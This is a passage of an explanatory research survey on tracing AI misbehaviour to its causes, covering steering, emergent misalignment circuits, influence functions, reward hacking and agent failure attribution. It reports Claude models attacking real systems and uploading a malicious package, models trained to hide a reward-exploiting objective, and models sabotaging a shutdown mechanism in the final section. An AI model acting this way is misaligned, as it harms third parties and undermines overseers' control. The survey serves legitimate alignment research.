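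Part of the problem is that steering often pushes activations much further than they normally move. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a simple language task, such as translating English into Spanish. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Shrinking them to the natural size removed almost all of the effect.

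Those experiments tested one task and one layer per model, and they did not study personas. Still, OpenAI's study of assistant latents used a steering strength of 0.4 times the typical length of the whole activation, which is probably much more than a single latent normally contributes.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the stored state between moves. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. This shows that later steps use the stored value. A similar test for a persona latent would require predicting how the misbehavior changes from one question to another.

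Steering may not identify a single direction for a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed vectors for the same trait in two ways. For sentiment in a Llama model, the vectors pointed more than 120 degrees apart, yet the steered outputs scored about the same. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. But their mathematical argument is sound for small changes. Adding a direction that has no effect on later layers to a steering vector gives a different vector that changes the output in the same way.

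The causes probably go back further than fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training and still found the persona latents. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activate such latents most strongly, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from them did. The rate reached up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when GPT-4o mini wrote from random documents. The researchers stress that the link to the original training is only a correlation, since they do not know whether the models ever saw these documents.

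### Three misaligned models with heads in common

Latents describe what activations represent, but not which components produce them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. A fourth copy, trained on benign medical advice, served as a control.

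For each misaligned model, researchers computed a direction from the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 toward that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

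To test whether the heads matter for behavior, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model while it wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
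| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. For the financial and sports models, there is good evidence that these heads carry the misbehavior, although it comes from only nine prompts. In the medical model, more than half of the misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the model must produce much of the effect.

Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads between the misaligned models and measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. Outputs from another misaligned model's heads restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in all three models.

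In the benign control, replacing the five heads from the medical model changed this preference only from −0.151 to −0.147. That makes it less likely that the heads respond to any medical fine-tuning. It does not show whether the same heads would rank highest after other harmless training. All the copies started from the same weights, so a head that strongly influences layer 23 in one copy will probably do so in the others.

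The experiment also does not locate the fault within the weights. The shared heads are in layers 18 and 21, and fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers that feed into them. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that replacing a head's output carries over these upstream differences. Weight patching could help separate heads that fine-tuning changed from heads that only pass on changes from earlier layers.

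### Controls for patches that restore an answer

A patch can also correct a model's answer without supplying the missing information. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) studied math problems that a model solves correctly until a misleading prompt makes it give a wrong answer. Some of these prompts contained incorrect worked examples, and others mixed a misleading riddle into the question. Copying one layer's activation at the first generated token from the correct run into the misled run often restored the right answer. This does not by itself show that the activation was a mediator, carrying the correct solution that the misleading prompt had removed.

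Tai requires three more comparisons before drawing such a conclusion. After choosing the layer on one set of problems, an investigator keeps it fixed and uses new problems to test random numbers with a similar spread, all zeros, and an activation from a different layer of the correct run. The table shows how often each patch restored the right answer in 100 problems:

| Model and prompt | Correct run | Random numbers | Zeros | Different layer |
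|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, riddle | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5, riddle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3, wrong examples | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |

For the riddles, random numbers worked about as well as the activation from the correct run, so the patch probably interrupted the wrong answer and let the model recover on its own. The correct activation had a clear advantage only with the wrong examples, and even there random numbers restored more than half of the answers. Tai proves that testing only the correct activation cannot distinguish these cases, because any recovery rate is compatible with random numbers working equally well or much worse.

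The correct activation may still have helped in the riddle cases, since the confidence intervals allow it an advantage of up to about 12 percentage points, and Tai's main criterion tolerates as much as 25. Passing the comparisons is also necessary but not sufficient to show mediation. But the comparisons take little effort, and without them a patch that merely disrupts an error can look like one that reverses its cause.

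The random heads in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment are a different control that tests whether the location matters. In a preliminary check, they also set the selected heads' outputs to zero, which reduced the preference for misaligned answers in all three models by 0.066 to 0.148, compared with at most 0.017 for random heads. Blocking these heads may therefore be enough to reduce the misbehavior, even without the original model's heads in their place.

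## How can misbehaviour be traced to training data or rewards?

The most reliable way to trace misbehaviour to a model's training is to change the suspected data or reward, train the model again, and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers use scores that take less compute to decide what to remove. These scores have worked best when a distinct group of examples caused the behaviour, and poorly when the cause was spread across the training data.

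### What input attribution reveals about training

Feature attribution methods such as integrated gradients explain a model's output in terms of the inputs to that run, holding the weights fixed. Training examples and rewards affect the output only through the weights, so these methods can't trace an error to them. For example, integrated gradients can't attribute a ventilation detector's error to the lack of cold mornings in its training records.

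An attribution can still give a clue if training taught the model to rely on something visible in the input. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a fault of this kind by training a network to tell birds from dogs on images in which they had placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy.

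Most attribution methods highlighted the background. For 13 of the 15 methods, the similarity between the method's output and an ideal map that marks only the background was between 0.44 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Adebayo and colleagues also report similarities between 0.78 and 0.98 with a second map, but they built that map partly from each method's own output, so the higher figures are less informative.

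The methods were much less useful for a second planted fault, wrong labels on 10% of the training images. Attributions for a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. An attribution map shows which pixels matter, and labelling a dog "bird" doesn't change where the dog is in the image.

Engineers often don't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays and dog photographs. In the training images, one class carried a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. Attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the image being explained, but they also tended to do so for networks that didn't rely on it. No method reliably revealed the blur.

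Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, for images without the tag, attributions would not alert an engineer to the fault. Their figures are more ambiguous. With integrated gradients, the maps from faulty and normal networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown faults. But an engineer with only the faulty network has nothing to compare its maps with, and a difference would not show that a hospital tag was responsible.

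The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use. Without a warning about possible faults, none of the explanations led people to clearly reject the faulty model. Among those who were warned, only users of TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, so it helped people test a suspicion they already had.

### Influence functions

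An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained model's weights, $z$ is the training example and $L(z,\theta^*)$ is the model's loss on it. The behaviour to explain is $\phi$, which is often the loss on one test example. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

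The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Moving the model along the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$ would make it worse at $z$. Giving $z$ more weight in training moves the model the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H^{-1}$ determines how far the weights move before the loss on the other examples stops them. The gradient of $\phi$ then converts this movement into a change in behavior.

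Suppose a detector learns a single number $\theta$, the valve opening it treats as normal. It trains on ten records. Nine show 40%, and one shows 90% because the unit was faulty. If the loss for each record is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, training sets $\theta$ to the average, 45. Let $\phi$ be $\theta$ itself. Then $\nabla\phi = 1$, $H = 1$ and the gradient for the faulty record is $45 - 90 = -45$, so its influence is 45. Removing one record in ten removes a tenth of the total weight, so the formula predicts $\theta$ will fall by 4.5. Retraining without the record lowers it by 5, to 40.

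The estimate is close because the example is simple. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which a language model's training may not have done. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, or leave it out and compare gradients directly. Because the formula scores each example separately, it misses effects that depend on a combination of examples.

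Retraining avoids these approximations because researchers actually change the training data. But it needs a control in which they remove the same number of random examples, since a smaller dataset can itself change a model. It also needs several runs, because two models trained on identical data can behave differently.

### Retraining misaligned models

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports such a test on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored each example's influence on the model's misaligned answers. They then removed 20% of the examples in different ways and trained 12 models for each:

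| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that it rated least harmful | About 47% |

The influence scores contain information about what causes misalignment, and the most harmful-looking examples were not the most influential. But removing the most influential fifth of the data prevented only about one in nine misaligned answers, because the rest was enough to cause the behavior. In another test, a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

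A training example's influence also depends on the model. Scores from separate runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. The researchers could not explain what makes an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these properties worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

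Influence functions can match training examples to the wording of an answer rather than to what is wrong with it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions connected the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues instead set $\phi$ to the model's activation along a direction for a trait such as "evil". This method pointed to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and in their retraining tests it was better than ordinary influence functions at selecting examples to remove.

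They also tested a shortcut that scores each example by its own activation along the trait direction. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of incorrect math solutions. Wrong calculations don't look evil, even though training on many of them can make a model behave badly. Searching for data that resembles the misbehavior can therefore miss the data that caused it.

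In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with dangerous requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. It learned this from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri used probes to find the pairs most closely related to the behavior. Retraining without those pairs reduced the behavior by 63%, and swapping which answer was marked as better reduced it by 78%. This is good evidence that the pairs were a large part of the cause.

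### Planted causes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples by writing several answers, called rollouts. Training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a cause in this process. A small Qwen model first learned from 10 examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Then, during reinforcement learning, some rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus.

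To confirm the cause, Nautiyal retrained a closely matched version of the model without the boosted rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing an equal number of other rollouts had no effect.

The attribution methods found the boosted rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps only by the size of their gradient did about as well, even though that ranking uses no information about "QZXBT". In this kind of training, a step changes the model only if some answers to the same prompt get higher rewards than others, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had mostly found the steps where the model learned anything, and among those steps they picked out the boosted rollouts no better than chance.

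The planted bonus did not account for all of the behaviour. In one run, the model still produced "QZXBT" on about 65% of the test prompts after retraining without the boosted rollouts, because the 10 initial examples had already taught it the association.

Experimenters can test an investigation from start to finish if they train the misbehaviour into a model themselves, because they then know the right answer. In a 2025 audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the experimenters trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the cause of its behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe this audit in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and they released a copy of the model and its datasets so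 that others can compare auditing methods.

Investigators may not always need the training data to discover what a model has learned. In a later benchmark published by Transformer Circuits Thread, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a tool that describes activations in words did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. But finding the examples or rewards the model learned from still requires access to the training process.

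### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model reward hacks when it earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the task. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed that models that learned to reward hack in its training environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's systems.

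*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, and that runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the runs that discovered a hack may have differed in other ways. A better test was to change the training prompts to present hacking as aligned behavior. Misalignment then stayed about as low as in models that had never learned to hack. The reward for hacking therefore seems to cause broad misalignment only when the model learns to hack in a context where hacking is wrong.

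The researchers also tried to teach this view beforehand, by training a model on documents that described hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model expressed the belief even under adversarial questioning, but it still became misaligned, so its stated view of hacking was a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to seek reward for its own sake, but this is hard to measure. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers a certain coding style, and the model starts using that style. Reward-seeking could explain the change, but the model may also have inferred that users like the style. OpenAI adds that the training may just have made the style more salient.

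In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught these models that the grader would reward one behaviour and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behaviour the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did. Because all the versions came from the same run, differences between starting models cannot explain the trend. The comparison does not show which tasks or rewards in the run were responsible.

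### Explanations after the event

When a released model misbehaves, its developer usually has to reconstruct the cause. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users in trials had rated it well.

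This account is plausible, and withdrawing the update was a reasonable repair whichever part of it was at fault. But withdrawal reverses every change in the update, so it can't show that the new reward was responsible. Repeating the training with only that reward removed would test this directly.

OpenAI had more specific evidence about a less serious problem, its models' tendency to mention goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without those words, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to otherwise similar answers.

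Retiring the personality reduced the mentions of goblins, but they rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. By then, training had spread the habit beyond the personality where it was most visible. To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.

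Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found no single cause. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

Anthropic searched its training for the origin of this biased reasoning. Examples appeared in the reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage them. More alignment training reduced the bias but, as with other repairs, this doesn't show that a lack of such training caused the problem.

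Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape test environments more often than others. In a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a model deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's production models never did. This controlled comparison shows that such training can lead to attacks, but it can't show that reward hacking caused the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5 never attacked in the simulation.

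### When no single item is the cause

A reward can strengthen a trait that it doesn't measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, whose simplest form is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 otherwise, $\bar z$ is the share of answers that show it, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, two accurate with $w = 1.5$ and two inaccurate with $w = 0.5$. If only the accurate answers are flattering, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 75%, although the reward was for accuracy. If one accurate and one inaccurate answer are flattering, the share stays at 50%, and if none are, it stays at zero.

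In this example, the rise in flattery requires a reward for accuracy, a link between accuracy and flattery, and a model that already flatters sometimes. Changing any one of these would prevent the rise, so each meets the counterfactual test for a cause.

The starting model also matters in larger experiments. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers, those without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

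Misbehaviour is hard to trace to particular examples when many parts of the training data can each produce it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied sycophancy that appeared in an OLMo 3 model during preference training. Removing up to 60,000 examples selected by probes barely reduced it, although the same method worked for other behaviours. Six similar training methods, which also learn from contrasts between good and bad answers, each produced at least as much sycophancy.

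In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested whether removing training documents selected by attribution methods would reduce many ordinary habits of an OLMo model. For most habits, no method did better than removing documents at random, with refusal as the main exception. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often. The methods did work when the researchers mixed data known to cause emergent misalignment into harmless data, so faulty methods probably don't fully explain the failures.

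A reader who tried to replicate part of the work could not reproduce one of the initial differences between models, so the exact figures need checking. Still, Rosser and Lee found that training on only a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems, could produce most of these habits. This suggests that the model had largely acquired them before fine-tuning, and that many different kinds of examples could bring them out.

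## When an agent fails after many steps, which instruction or step was the cause?

The most direct way to find the cause is to change one instruction or step, rerun the agent from that point, and see whether it still fails. Investigators often can't do this because they no longer have a working copy of the system or the websites it used have changed. They then have to infer the cause from a log of what the agent did.

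An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages to other agents. Each step's output becomes part of the input to later steps. If an agent copies the wrong price from a web page, the bill's total will be wrong even if the agent adds it up correctly. Similarly, the ventilation unit's controller responded normally to a false reading from the broken temperature sensor.

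### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of the step to look for. Let $\tau$ be a run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Now replace the action that agent $i$ took at step $t$ with a correct one, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The step is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

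If a run has several decisive steps, the earliest counts as the cause. This is close to the usual definition of a root cause, but whether a step counts as decisive depends heavily on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues keep the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness".

A literal reading of that definition can lead us to blame a harmless mistake. Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 3, finds the right page anyway, and misreads a table on it at step 8. If correcting step 3 also makes every later step correct, the run succeeds and step 3 is decisive. If the agent instead continues as it normally would after the correction, it will probably misread the table again, so only step 8 is decisive.

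The second reading is more sensible, but under it a failure has no decisive step if the agent made two unrelated mistakes that would each have spoiled the answer. Redundant components in a neural network cause the same problem.

### How experts labelled the failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used their definition to build a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. An algorithm built 126 of these systems, each for a single question. The last system, Magentic-One, accounts for the other 58 failures. It is a hand-built team of five agents with different skills, such as browsing the web or reading files.

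Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they recorded the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, then checked each other's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because checking a web search could mean visiting every site the agent had visited.

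Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and some disagreement remained when they voted on each other's uncertain cases. They resolved these disagreements through discussion, but agreement among three people doesn't prove that a label is right. The experts used the logs to judge what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts also had to choose the most severe one, which is not always the earliest decisive one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit that this choice can be subjective.

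Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. The models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved it to narrow down where the mistake was. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the hand-built system, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%.

Later methods do better. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters specifically for this task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, compare its best reported step-level accuracy on Who&When with that of SDBL, a method from 2026:

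| Method | Hand-built system | Automatically generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 20.68% | 42.86% |
| SDBL | 27.78% | 33.33% |

Neither method is better on both parts. The hand-built part has only 58 failures, so SDBL's lead there is about four cases. A developer who relied on either method would still look at the wrong step more than half the time.

These scores measure agreement with the experts, which may not be the same as finding the cause. AgenTracer was trained on failures that its developers had labelled differently, by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults. When its answer differs from the experts' label, the label could be wrong.

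### Following an error from stage to stage

Most of these methods treat a log as text to read. *AgentSoV* instead adapts a model from manufacturing, where a fault at one station can cause defects at later ones. It groups an agent system's steps into stages and describes each stage with two equations:

$$x_k = \underbrace{F_k x_{k-1}}_{\text{carried over}} + \underbrace{B_k u_k}_{\text{new information}} + \underbrace{H_k z_k}_{\text{fault}} + \underbrace{w_k}_{\text{noise}}$$

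$$y_k = C_k x_k + v_k$$

The state $x_k$ is a short list of numbers that describes the condition of stage $k$, and $F_k$ determines how much of the previous stage's state carries over. The vector $u_k$ represents the information given to the stage, and $B_k$ determines how that information affects the state. A fault enters as the disturbance $z_k$, and $H_k$ determines which parts of the state it changes. An investigator can't see the state, only $y_k$, which could be a numerical summary of an agent's message. $C_k$ determines which parts of the state show up in $y_k$. The terms $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise.

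A disturbance at stage $k$ then changes the measurement at a later stage $\ell$ by

$$C_\ell F_\ell F_{\ell-1} \cdots F_{k+1} H_k\, z_k$$

Read from right to left, the matrices in front of $z_k$ show how the disturbance enters the state, passes through each later stage, and becomes visible. Their product is the disturbance's signature.

In the paper's example, a user asks which two countries in ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian states, have the capitals furthest apart. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, asks a web agent to look this up. The web agent wrongly returns Jakarta and Bangkok. The orchestrator passes this pair to a coding agent, which turns it into an answer that is wrong only because the pair was wrong.

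Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe the state with three numbers, for retrieval, reasoning and verification. The table shows the values they chose for illustration. The first two rows are the columns of $H$, and the last three are the columns of $F_2$:

| One unit of | Adds to retrieval | Adds to reasoning | Adds to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval error | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
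| Retrieval deviation from stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning deviation from stage 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verification deviation from stage 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

If the web agent works at stage 1 and the coding agent at stage 2, an error of size 1 changes the state as follows:

| | Web agent retrieves the wrong pair | Coding agent reasons badly |
|---|---|---|
| Change at stage 1 | (1, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
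| Change at stage 2 | (0.9, 0.45, 0.32) | (0, 1, 0) |

The two errors are easy to tell apart when all of these numbers are visible. But if only the reasoning number at stage 2 is visible, a retrieval error of size 2 looks the same as a reasoning error of size 0.9. Measuring the web agent's output too would distinguish them, because a later reasoning error can't cause a deviation at stage 1.

An investigator first fits the model to runs without faults. The model then predicts what each stage of a failed run should have produced, and the investigator looks for the disturbances that best explain the deviations. Like a conditional outlier score, the method evaluates each stage given what came before it. The matrix $H$ has to come from knowledge of the system or from failures whose origin is known.

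Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of system. The table shows how often each approach found the exact faulty step or, for AEGIS, the exact set of faulty agents. "Without carry-over" means they set $F$ to zero, so errors could not pass from one stage to the next.

| Test | Random guess | Best GPT-5.5 result | AgentSoV without carry-over | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (a chain of tool calls) | 11.7% | 16.5% | 27.6% | 37.5% |
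| Magentic-One (an orchestrator and its team) | 13.6% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
| AEGIS (a network of agents) | 9.0% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |

AgentSoV did better than GPT-5.5 on all three, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. The 39.3% on Magentic-One is not directly comparable with the Who&When scores. Random guessing was right 13.6% of the time in this test, more than the best original result on the hand-built system, so there were probably fewer steps to choose from.

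The results give mixed support to the idea that the method works because it traces errors between stages. Carry-over clearly helped on the chain of tool calls. It made almost no difference on AEGIS, and its 3.4-point gain on Magentic-One is similar to the variation between repeated runs. A second version of the method, trained on labelled failures, however, gained 11 points from carry-over on Magentic-One. Still, much of AgentSoV's advantage over GPT-5.5 seems to come from a good model of what each stage normally produces.

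The fitted model can also estimate how much a stage's input influences the final output. On Magentic-One, the stages where failures began were not necessarily the most influential ones. Average influence on a failing stage also faded quickly, from 0.40 for the input immediately before it to 0.13 for the input four stages earlier. Ranking steps by influence would therefore favor recent ones, even when the error began much earlier.

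### What a replay can add

AgentSoV needs only a log of the failure and a set of normal runs, and on the tool-call test it took about 0.02 seconds per log. Replaying a run after correcting one step is much more demanding, because it requires a working copy of the agents and their surroundings and someone to supply the correct action. One replay is also not enough, because language models generate text partly at random.

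A replay tests whether the correction prevents the failure. AgentSoV can't show this, because an unusual step that it flags may have had no effect on the outcome. AgentSoV could also miss an error that looks normal. For example, "Jakarta and Bangkok" is as ordinary a phrase as the correct pair of cities, so a numerical summary of the text might hardly differ between the two.

Replays can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent. Giving the coding agent the correct pair of cities would fix the final answer, even though the coding agent was not at fault. Choosing the earliest decisive step avoids this mistake, but only if the investigator also tests the web agent's step.

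Anthropic studied the cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck, which the transcript alone could not have shown.

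The edits also changed Anthropic's explanation of the Mythos 5 incident. In July 2026, Anthropic had used the models' written reasoning to suggest that they attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often and behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

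The simulation story may still have been part of the cause, since clear enough proof against it did stop the model. In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from the incident without the preceding transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. The earlier steps had apparently affected how the model read later evidence, much as a wrong search result affects the agents that receive it, and this may explain why the story lasted so long.

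Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Missing information about permission was therefore a cause of that incident, though it may not have been for Mythos 5.

### Changing the instructions

An investigator can test the original instructions in the same way, by rewording them and running the task again. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind did this to find out why some models resist being shut down.

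In an experiment by Palisade Research, models solved a series of simple math problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This could be a sign of self-preservation, but the models also had an unfinished task and might not have known which instruction took priority.

The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

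| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure to comply, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

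Clarifying the priority of the instructions eliminated the resistance, and so did removing the unfinished task, so the resistance in this test depended on both unclear instructions and an unfinished task. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that ambiguity explained the behavior better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out a weak preference for survival.

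Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In 89% of the runs where the model had a warning but did not comply, its reasoning included uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The Mythos 5 case is a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but here the reasoning agrees with the results of changing the prompt.

The version that gave shutdown priority also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, so some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% may come from explaining how to comply. The test that threatened the model with replacement is also weak evidence against self-preservation, because the researchers added the threat only to a prompt that already secured full compliance. A mild survival drive would have been easier to detect in the version with 84% compliance, where the threat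 could more easily have changed the model's behavior.

One critic replied that a model that obeys an explicit order may still pose a more general danger. It may recognize that staying on is useful for almost any goal, but give more weight to the order. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers answered that the experiment was consistent with a narrower explanation, that the model resists shutdown only because it would interrupt the assigned task. If so, developers could control the behavior by controlling the task and its limits.

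This disagreement is mainly about what future models will do, and rewording one prompt can't settle it. The experiment shows that unclear priorities caused much of the resistance in this test, but not why training produced a model that keeps working when priorities are unclear.

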